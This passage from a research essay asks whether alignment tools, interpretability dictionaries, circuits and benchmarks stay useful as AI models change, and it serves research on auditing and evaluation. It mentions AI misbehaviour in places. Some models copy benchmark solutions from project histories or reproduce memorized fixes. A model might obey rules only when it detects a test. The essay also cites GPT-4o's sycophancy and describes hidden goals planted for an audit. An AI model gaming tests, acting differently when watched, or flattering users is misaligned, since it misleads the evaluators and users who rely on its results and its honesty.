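The same bottleneck has appeared wherever people have to check AI scanners' findings. In six months, Anthropic's models identified over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, but its staff could review only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that pace, reviewing the rest would take almost two years. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) therefore lets developers choose to receive unreviewed reports. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran describe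 in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). Google paused its reward program for open-source bugs after a surge in automated submissions, because most of them were invalid, as Kelly reports in *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026).

### Which of these advantages alignment research has

OSS-Fuzz has lasted because its harnesses connect to a stable interface, it reruns every test automatically, and a crash is a clear sign of failure. Alignment research has some of these advantages much more than others.

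Tests of a model's behavior have a fairly stable interface because chat models accept and return text. A researcher can put an old question to a new model with little extra work, and shared evaluation software such as Inspect already handles the connection. Tools for reading a model's internals have a much less stable interface. NNsight can fetch the values at a given point in many different models, but a researcher cannot assume that those values represent the same thing in each.

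Rerunning tests automatically mostly requires money and permission. A shared service could run a set of tests on every new model on its release day, much as OSS-Fuzz does with each day's code. Tracing a failure to its cause would be harder. OSS-Fuzz can rebuild any earlier version of a program and search for the change responsible. Few outsiders can examine a commercial model at different stages of its training, and developers withdraw many old models.

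Changes between AI models can also be larger. Zhu and Böhme observe that most code in a project is relatively old and never changes, and Görz and colleagues note that many of the programs they studied were mature. A new version of such a program is mostly old code. A model trained from scratch has entirely new weights, so the 9,609 harness versions are poor evidence of how long a tool for studying those weights will last. They are better evidence about tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The comparison is still limited, because developers may train a model on the tests it has to face, whereas a program does not learn to pass the fuzzer's tests.

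Alignment research most lacks a clear sign of failure. A program crash is plainly a failure, but someone usually has to judge whether an AI model's answer was deceptive or merely mistaken. If people judge every answer, the test depends on human labor, as the vulnerability database does. Using another AI model as the judge makes the test easier to run, but that model can be wrong. MASK, the honesty test, partly avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers with each other.

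Models also often give different answers to the same question. Ding and Le Goues found that developers had left 86 percent of "flaky" bugs, which do not reliably recur, unfixed, compared with 12 percent of other bugs. A failure that a model shows once in a hundred attempts would be easy to dismiss in the same way. If testers repeat the question 1,000 times, they can expect about ten failures, enough to show that the problem is real and to check whether the next model fails this way less often.

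Programmers faced a similar problem with bugs like Heartbleed, and they built sanitizers to make silent errors visible. Alignment researchers can do the same for some kinds of misconduct. For example, they can give a model a task on a simulated computer, tell it not to open a certain file, and have software record any attempt to open it. This test needs no human judgment and can run unchanged on later models that can use a computer. It does not catch a model that obeys the rule only because it detects signs of a test.

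## What carries over when researchers look inside a new AI model

According to premise 3 of the objection, AI models change so much between generations that little of an asset's value survives. This is most plausible for interpretability, because researchers who study a model's internal activity rely on details that differ from one model to the next. Much of the field's shared work consists of sparse autoencoders and the labels for their features.

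### How researchers train and label an SAE

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, for every token (a word or piece of a word). An SAE works on the activity at one such place in the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual way to train one:

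1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the list of numbers, x, for each token.
2. Use an encoder to turn x into a score for each of many thousands of features, f = σ(Ax + a). A is a matrix, a is a list of constants, and σ sets low scores to zero, so that only a few dozen or a few hundred features stay active.
3. Use a decoder to rebuild the original list from the active features, x̂ = Bf + b. Each column of B is the pattern of activity that one feature contributes.
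4. Adjust A, a, B and b to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of active features), where λ sets how heavily the second term counts. The first term penalizes inaccurate copies and the second penalizes using many features.

Researchers usually judge the copy by its explained variance, the share of the variation in x that x̂ reproduces.

Training produces features without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model to summarize what they have in common. They can then test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, warn that such a label describes when a feature is active, which may differ from what the feature does to the model's output. They instead calculate from the weights which words a feature recognizes or promotes. This requires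 no text or second language model, so repeating it on a new model takes little compute. However, only about a quarter of the features they examined in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of words.

Researchers currently repeat both the training and the labeling for every model. Developers usually start training from random weights, so two models can store the same information in different arrangements. An encoder trained on one model gives meaningless scores on another, and often cannot run at all because the two models' lists have different lengths. The labels don't transfer either, since feature 5,000 might stand for chess in one SAE and for legal citations in the next. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, call this repeated work a growing "transparency tax".

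He and colleagues trained their own suite of SAEs on three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. They trained SAEs at three places in every layer of the two smaller models, but at only one place in each of the first nine layers of the largest. The smallest model has 28 layers, which gives 84 places. With two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity at each place, that makes 336 SAEs for that model alone. The team used 14 data-center GPUs and about nine billion tokens of text.

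Labeling the features is a large job too. Even with the smaller dictionary of about 16,000 features, one SAE at each of the 84 places gives 1.4 million features. At a minute each, one person would need more than 11 years of full-time work to label them, so researchers leave the labeling to language models.

### Two SAEs of the same model disagree

The obvious way to keep the labels would be to train a new SAE and match its features to the old ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how well this works when the model has not changed. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and varied only the random numbers from which training started.

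They then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two features' patterns, which is 1 if the patterns point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7.

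Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 42 percent of their features in Pythia 160M, a small research model with 160 million weights. In Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of 131,000 features, the figure was 30 percent. Many of the unshared features still had a clear meaning. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest available match in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35 percent of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

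This makes labels harder to carry over by matching. But the model was identical each time, so the loss comes from the instrument and not from a change in the model. Two surveyors might similarly divide one city into different districts. Longer training and an older type of SAE gave more overlap, while larger dictionaries gave less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

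### One dictionary for several models

If separately trained dictionaries don't match, researchers can train one dictionary on several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of about a billion weights each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has a different developer and divides text into tokens in its own way.

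The method has four parts:

1. Software cuts the text into stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models, and records each model's activity at the end of each stretch.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns that activity into scores for a common list of features.
3. The software rescales the scores so that no model dominates, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Half the time it uses the scores of one randomly chosen model instead, so that each encoder also learns to work alone.
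4. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activity from the chosen features. The decoder also has to rebuild it from the other models' scores, which pushes each feature to mean the same thing in every model.

SAEs that were each trained for a single model explained 83.1 percent of the variance on average. The shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent when each model used it alone, or 96.6 percent as much. When run separately on a typical stretch of text, the four encoders agreed on 59 of their 128 features.

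Ognev and colleagues also tested whether one label could describe a feature in all four models. They scored each label from 0 to 1 for how clearly it picked out the text on which the feature was active. Labels that scored at least 0.9 in one model averaged 0.85 across all four. Only 17 percent of features had a label that good in any model. Dedicated SAEs had no larger share of clear labels in the same test, so the shortage comes from automatic labeling, not from sharing.

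The features' effects on the models' output matched less well. When the researchers scored how strongly each feature responded to its concept in the input and influenced related words in the output, the correlations between models were only about 0.5. A label may correctly describe what a feature detects in a new model but not how the model uses it. This is a serious gap for alignment because a safety team wants to know whether a representation of deception leads the model to deceive someone, and the same representation can appear when the model is only processing a detective story.

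### Adding a new model to a finished dictionary

The more important test for premise 3 is adding a model after the dictionary is finished. Ognev and colleagues froze everything they had trained, which left the existing features and labels unchanged, and gave the new model its own encoder and decoder. They ran the old models and the new one on the same text. The old models' scores determined which features should be active, and they trained the new encoder to select the same ones. As before, the new model's scores alone determined the selection half the time.

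| Model added | How it differs from the original models | Explained variance, compared with a dedicated SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four original models, after training on the other three | Another developer | 97.9 percent on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Newer generation, with a different mechanism in three-quarters of its layers | 97.2 percent |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Version of an original model with further training to follow instructions | 100.6 percent |
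| Hunyuan-1.8B | Another developer | 101.0 percent |

Figures above 100 percent are possible because a dedicated SAE is also imperfect. Qwen3.5 is the most relevant case because it has the kind of design change that critics expect to make interpretability tools obsolete. It is a successor to one of the original models, but most of its layers replace the transformer's usual attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, with a variant that needs less computation. The old dictionary still described the new model almost as well as one made for it. But when the researchers did not let the new model alone determine the choice, the figure for Qwen3.5 fell to 43 percent.

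The new encoder and decoder are as large as those of a dedicated SAE with the same number of features, so this approach mainly saves labeling work. It also lets researchers compare models feature by feature, which they cannot do with separate dictionaries.

These results cover only models of up to about two billion weights, English text and one depth in each model. Ognev and colleagues report that the same recipe gave different results at another depth. A frozen dictionary also has no feature for a concept that none of the older models had. High explained variance doesn't rule this out, because a rare concept adds very little to the total variance. If a more capable model learned to recognize when someone was testing it, and the older models could not, the dictionary might have no feature for that and still explain 97 percent of the variance.

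### Cheaper ways to reuse old work

Other researchers have tried to avoid training a new encoder and decoder. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) converted activity between a small model and a large one using simple functions called stitches. A stitch multiplies the list of numbers from one model by a matrix and adds constants, to approximate the list that the other model would produce for the same text. Researchers can then use the small model's SAE on the large model by converting the large model's activity with one stitch, applying the SAE and converting the result back with a second stitch.

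The converted SAE was much worse than one trained for the large model. When the team moved it from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, it left up to 42 percent of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the smaller model's list is shorter, so the SAE cannot detect everything on the larger model's list. The converted SAE was more useful as a starting point for further training. On a pair of small Pythia models, starting from it reduced the computing needed to reach about 90 percent explained variance by 30 to 50 percent, even counting the computing used for the stitch.

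That still leaves 50 to 70 percent of the original training cost. Upkeep at that level was too expensive in the earlier example, where the tools saved users $4 million a year. All the pairs also came from one family and shared the same training data and the same way of dividing text into tokens.

Puri and colleagues' approach needs no SAE for the new model. They start from a labeled dictionary, which they call a Concept Atlas. Theirs consists of Gemma Scope's features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They run both models on the same 500,000 passages and find the rotation that best lines up their activity. A researcher can then look up which parts of the new model correspond to a concept in the atlas. For the atlas's chess feature, the method found parts of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were most active on chess commentary.

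Puri and colleagues estimate that their linear alignment lowers the cost of interpreting a new model by a factor of 10 to 100. However, this approach loses detail. When Ognev and colleagues tried a linear alignment of this type with their own dictionary, it explained only 69 percent as much variance as a dedicated sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a Gemma model, and 67 percent as much on Qwen3.5. Puri and colleagues designed their method to search for concepts and steer a model towards them, which may not require an accurate copy of the model's activity.

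### Looking for what is new

An auditor may care more about what the old dictionary misses than about what it covers. To find what is missed, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a dictionary of 65,536 features on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and attach a fifth model by fitting only a decoder. They then subtract everything the dictionary's features can explain and train a small separate sparse autoencoder on the remainder.

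Mistral 7B attached fairly well by the standards of this method, with 41 percent explained variance, compared with 47 to 69 percent for the models on the panels. Qwen2.5 7B reached only 27 percent. It had reached 47 percent in another dictionary whose panel included it, so the drop came mostly from leaving it out. This is the best evidence here for premise 3. These models are larger than the ones Ognev and colleagues used, and the old dictionary described Qwen2.5 7B poorly. The method may partly explain the poor fit, since fitting only a decoder also did worse than fitting both an encoder and a decoder in their tests.

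The remainder was useful for finding hidden goals. Wu and Che gave both models three odd goals, one at a time, such as promoting an invented dessert brand or defending ancient Greek astronomy. They then ranked the remainder's features by how much more active each was on relevant text, and the feature for the planted goal came first in all six cases. They also tried standard methods on Mistral, where the best such feature ranked 12th in a newly trained SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the top features removed the behavior completely.

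With this approach, an old dictionary helps because the new model differs from it. But the approach would miss a fault shared by every model on the panel, because the dictionary would include that fault and it would not stand out in the remainder. Wu and Che also planted the goals themselves with a small amount of extra training, and a goal that developed during ordinary training might be harder to isolate.

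### Whether circuits persist

A published finding about how a model performs a task can outlast the tools that produced it. Interpretability researchers often present such a finding as a circuit, the small part of the model that carries out the task. To check a circuit, they replace the activity in the rest of the model with activity from a different input and see whether the model still gives the original answer.

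In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to predict "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, detect the repeated name, others use this to turn attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer.

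Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia 160M, one head that copied names suddenly stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens. But when some heads lost a function, others took it over, and the sequence of steps stayed the same through the rest of training. The larger models used the same steps with small differences. A description of the steps would have remained correct even after a diagram naming particular heads had gone out of date, which would have happened within one training run.

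Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes that researchers specify what they expect to carry over between models. Two circuits may share a function, a position in the model, a time at which they develop in training, a relation to other parts, or a pattern in the weights. He tested timing and position for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs at each of four model sizes. The heads appeared after about two billion tokens in nearly every case, somewhat earlier in larger models, but their position varied much more.

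Other papers also report that models can compute the same things in different places. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models that write code and found that both had circuits for the same concepts, but in different layers and built up in different ways. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face) were 52 to 82 percent similar in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families.

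Some of the remaining difference again comes from flaws in the research tools. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automated search for circuits three times on each of five Pythia models. All three searches found 1 percent of the connections that appeared for only one type of input, and 57 to 82 percent of the core connections common to every type. Many published circuit diagrams probably include connections that a second search of the same model would not find.

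The core was least reproducible in the largest model, which had 1.4 billion weights, just as Paulo and Belrose's SAEs agreed least on the largest model they tested. Results from small models may not hold as well for models hundreds of times larger. Tigges and colleagues add that harder tasks may allow many different solutions, so models could agree less on the behaviors that concern alignment researchers.

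### The convergence hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models grow and learn from more data, they converge on a common way of representing the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this Platonic Representation Hypothesis were true, tools built for today's models would fit later ones increasingly well.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence from Huh and colleagues, who had used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture-caption pair, Huh and colleagues used an image model to list the ten most similar pictures and a language model to list the ten most similar captions, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. With so few pairs to choose from, two models can agree only because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues found an overlap of 13.5 percent in the original collection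 and 0.8 percent in a collection of 15 million. They also found that, on several measures, more capable language models were no longer becoming more similar to image models.

This strongly challenges the claim that text and images lead to the same representation. But premise 3 is mainly about language models, and for those the same experiments favor carry-over. When both models in a pair handled text, or both handled images, they still overlapped by 35 to 62 percent in the larger collections. Six language models from different families also produced closely matching patterns of similarity among image descriptions within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

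The similarity between language models may come more from their training data than from any general law, since developers all train on much the same internet text. It could weaken if developers used different data or relied on long training by trial and error. The measurements also concern descriptions of everyday objects. Two models could both represent two breeds of dog as alike and still differ in how they represent their own goals. Paxson and Floyd required an invariant of internet traffic to hold in a very wide range of environments. Similarity between language models is a promising candidate but has not yet met that standard.

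### The dispute over interpretability's record

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a broader charge. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, write that new findings in the field have routinely caused excitement but "none have stood the test of time". They are criticizing mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain models through their individual parts and circuits, and give five examples:

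- Researchers generated images to show what individual neurons respond to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly determined a model's decision, yet they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences.
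- Google DeepMind spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the explanation worked less well after a slight change to the format of the task.
- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind gave such research lower priority in March 2025.

They think complex systems are better studied from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule.

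The charge differs from premise 3 because none of the five methods worked on one generation of models and then failed on the next. Their problems appeared on the models that researchers were studying at the time. The charge is a serious objection to this kind of infrastructure, but it doesn't depend on the target changing. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the benefits of such tools are small to begin with, and funding them would be a mistake even if developers never released another model.

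Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers skeptics in general and does not mention Hendrycks. He argues that interpretability has already improved AI systems and lists several cases. In one, researchers studying transformers discovered induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. This discovery helped others design better state space models, a quite different family of designs that includes Mamba.

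But Potts concedes that he still can't point to a success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, researchers found and fixed the problem without analyzing circuits, as far as the public knows. If Potts had to vouch for a model's safety himself, he would rely mainly on tests of its behavior for now and invest in interpretability for the longer term.

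Later evidence on SAEs is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies. In one benchmark, where the task was to make a model answer in a chosen language, a method based on SAEs scored 42.3 and a simpler one scored 84.5, although the two acted on different layers. Some common measures of feature interpretability also gave similar scores for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The survey still finds a reusable list of features useful when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. A simple detector needs examples of the behavior it should catch, and auditors don't have examples of a problem nobody has noticed yet.

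### How much carries over

For interpretability, premise 3 is wrong about methods and the broad outline of some findings, but right about trained SAEs, which nobody can use on an unrelated model without further work. Labels used to be lost along with the SAEs, but now seem largely reusable if researchers build a shared dictionary in advance. The evidence for this comes from very small models, and the weaker result for Qwen2.5 is a reason to test larger ones before paying for a large dictionary.

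The table counts models of up to 3 billion weights as small. Most of the studies above used models no larger than about 9 billion weights, far smaller than the most capable models. The main exception is the basic method of training SAEs, which researchers have also applied to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, as Paulo and Belrose note.

| Part of the work | Carry-over to a new model | Main evidence | Shown only on small models? |
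|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, with separate SAEs | Low, since most features have no close match even in a second SAE of the same model | Paulo and Belrose | No, up to 8 billion weights |
| Labels, with a shared dictionary | High for what a feature detects, moderate for what it does | Ognev and colleagues | Yes |
| Trained SAEs | None without adaptation, but 30 to 50 percent less computing for a new SAE in the same family | Chen and colleagues | Yes, for the saving |
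| Methods | High, since the same basic recipe works across many families | He and colleagues | No, also on much larger models |
| Findings about the steps of a computation | High for a few simple tasks, unknown for complex ones | Tigges and colleagues | Yes |
| Findings about exact locations | Low, and sometimes lost within one training run | Tigges and colleagues, Trott | Yes |

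## How long AI benchmarks and evaluation tools stay useful

Much alignment research judges a model only by what it does when given questions or tasks. A set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule is a benchmark. Researchers can use the same benchmark on a new model whose weights look nothing like the old one's, so Premise 3, the claim that little carries over from one generation to the next, should be weakest here. Whether it holds depends on whether we mean the questions, the software that runs them or the record of past scores.

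### How fast benchmarks saturate

A benchmark saturates when the best models all score about the same, close to the highest score that any model has reached. It can then no longer show which of them is better. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI says in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that most benchmarks saturate within months and that really good ones may last a year or two.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

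saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The index is near 1 if the gap between the models is small compared with the SE, and near 0 if the gap is large.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 80 percent and the fifth-best scores 76 percent. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if there were only √400, or 20, questions, because otherwise a few very large benchmarks would distort the comparison. This gives a standard error of 13 percentage points and an index of 0.91, which is in their highest category. Using all 400 questions would give a standard error of 3 points and an index of 0.15, which they would call low.

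By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 42.9 percent of those less than two years old and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The difference between the two age groups is not statistically significant, and the figure for newer benchmarks is more worrying for anyone planning to build one.

The total of 29 saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions. When the researchers used the full number instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. This also lowers every index, so fewer benchmarks would count as saturated. The formula partly explains why they found that benchmarks with more questions saturate less. They found no benefit from keeping questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had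 private questions. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age.

Saturation matters less for some safety tests than for tests of ability. A developer who wants to know whether a model will help with a crime does not need to rank the models that refuse. The same questions can still show when a later model stops refusing, much as OSS-Fuzz reruns old crashing inputs. But this works only if models pass for the right reason, and they may instead pass because they saw the answers in training.

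### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI could do a programmer's work. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the description and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else.

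OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many faulty problems, so three experts checked each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of them at the time. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company then stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same.

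One reason was that the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In others, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

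These flaws had been in the benchmark since 2024, but they mattered more as models improved. A model that solves a third of the problems fails about 335, and the 82 flawed ones can explain at most a quarter of those failures. A model that scores 80.9 percent fails only about 96, so the flawed problems could explain most of them. A benchmark can therefore become less useful as models improve, because its own errors can account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

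The other reason was contamination, which means that a model's training data included the test's problems or answers. The 12 projects are public, and developers train on public code. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, trying different approaches over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the project had added in a later release. The tests required that setting even though the description did not.

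Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems contained errors, but the 82 problems OpenAI found to be flawed make up at least 16 percent of the full set.

Contamination gives premise 3 some support, since an old question can become less useful for testing a new model. But contamination does not require any change in how models work, because a new model with the same design would do better on questions whose answers had entered its training data.

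### New questions for old

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The next day a programmer who had checked 100 of its problems at random published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reported that many of its tests barely checked whether the code worked. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it. By then it had audited the 731 public problems and found about 30 percent of them faulty, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' stored histories. Evaluators can prevent this kind of cheating, as Epoch does for SWE-bench Verified by deleting everything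 in the history that came after the bug report and cutting off network access.

Errors are common in other benchmarks too. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult academic questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found that the reference answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible. If the whole exam had the same error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84 percent. The exam's organizers have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they regularly update with corrections and new questions, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

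New questions do not always stay difficult for long. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026. By November, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt. Some of this improvement may come from how the questions were selected, because a model that got a question wrong once in four attempts may have failed by chance.

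The researchers separated the leading models more clearly by scoring the same questions more strictly. They had arranged the 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and now required a model to answer the whole group correctly on every repeat. Under this rule, the five best models scored between 80.5 and 92.4 percent, a spread of about 12 points, compared with two on single attempts. About four-fifths of the questions remain private, which should slow contamination, and Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

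Premise 3 is often right about particular sets of questions, which may remain useful for only a year or two, and sometimes much less. But people can use a benchmark as soon as it is finished, and developers reported SWE-bench Verified scores for about 18 months. That can be long enough to justify writing the questions, especially if the whole field uses the same set.

### Software that outlasts the questions

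The software for running tests has lasted better than the tests themselves because it isn't tied to a particular model. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free evaluation software, a test has three parts: a dataset of questions and correct answers, a "solver" that determines how to prompt the model and what tools to give it, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The researcher names the model only when starting the test, and can run the same test on a different model by changing one name in the command.

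The institute made Inspect public in May 2024. Inspect's documentation includes examples with GPT-4 and Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. In 2026, Epoch used Inspect to test OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.1. So Inspect has worked with at least three generations of OpenAI's models: GPT-4, the first models trained to reason at length, and GPT-5 and its successors. Epoch also gives models tools for running commands and editing files. It chose these tools partly because they had lasted through several generations of models with minor changes.

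Many organizations use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* counts more than 240 contributors and more than 200 ready-made tests, and reports that other governments use the software. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI can work on its own, has built its testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Its post *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the company expected that building better tests faster would make up for the work of moving its existing ones, and that it trusted the institute to maintain Inspect for at least a few years. Ecosyste.ms recorded 1.9 million downloads in one month of 2025, but this is a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems may download the same package thousands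 of times.

This durability takes a lot of upkeep. The release list in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) shows 125 new versions in the year to May 16, 2026, or about one every three days. Version 0.3.271 followed in September. The institute does this work once for all users. The ready-made tests also need upkeep, which a London nonprofit, Generality Labs, now provides. According to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the nonprofit accepts new code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a faulty test has to submit records of the problem for the staff to review.

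Better software can also make old scores less useful. In February 2026 Epoch updated its SWE-bench Verified tests, giving models better tools and a higher limit on the text they could process. The same models then scored significantly higher. Epoch reran the most important models and now leaves the older results out of its standard graph. A score depends on the questions and the software as well as the model, so researchers who change the questions or the software need to retest the old models to continue the series.

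### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers who want to study AI progress over many years face a problem similar to measuring a child's height with a series of short rulers. A single benchmark covers only part of the range, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model m has a capability C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is:

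score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Only differences in capability matter, so the researchers have to choose a zero point and a unit. They do this by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. An example with two benchmarks and two models shows how the other values follow from this choice.

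| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73 percent | 27 percent |
| New model | 95 percent | 50 percent |

1. Give benchmark A a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.
2. Since σ(1) is 73 percent and σ(3) is 95 percent, the old model has a capability of 1 and the new model has a capability of 3.
3. The new model scores 50 percent on benchmark B, so B has a difficulty of 3.
4. The old model scores 27 percent on B, and σ(−1) is 27 percent. Therefore α_B(1 − 3) = −1, and B has a slope of 0.5.

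If a still newer model scores 73 percent on B, then 0.5(C − 3) = 1, so its capability C is 5. Nobody has to test it on A, where it would score over 99 percent. Researchers can stop using A and continue the series with B, as long as some models have scores on both tests.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Real scores never match the formula exactly, so they chose the values that fit all the scores best. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year.

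Epoch AI keeps a version of the scale up to date. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) used the scale to show that GPT-4 led all other models for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model had led for much more than three months. A benchmark that saturated in 2024 could not have shown this on its own. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and identifies the shortage of benchmarks that span enough models as the main limit on its analysis.

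Faults in the benchmarks, including contamination, also affect the scale. It reduces each model to one number, although models have different strengths. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. One number works fairly well for ability because capable models tend to do well on many different tests, but a model that is honest about facts may still break rules when it works alone. Researchers would have to check whether alignment tests belong on one scale before linking them.

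An archive of benchmark runs built to calculate scores can also help show what those scores missed. About two weeks after OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reported that four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects would have rejected many of the AI-written changes they reviewed, even though the changes had passed the tests. METR used runs that Epoch had already stored.

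### When developers withdraw old models

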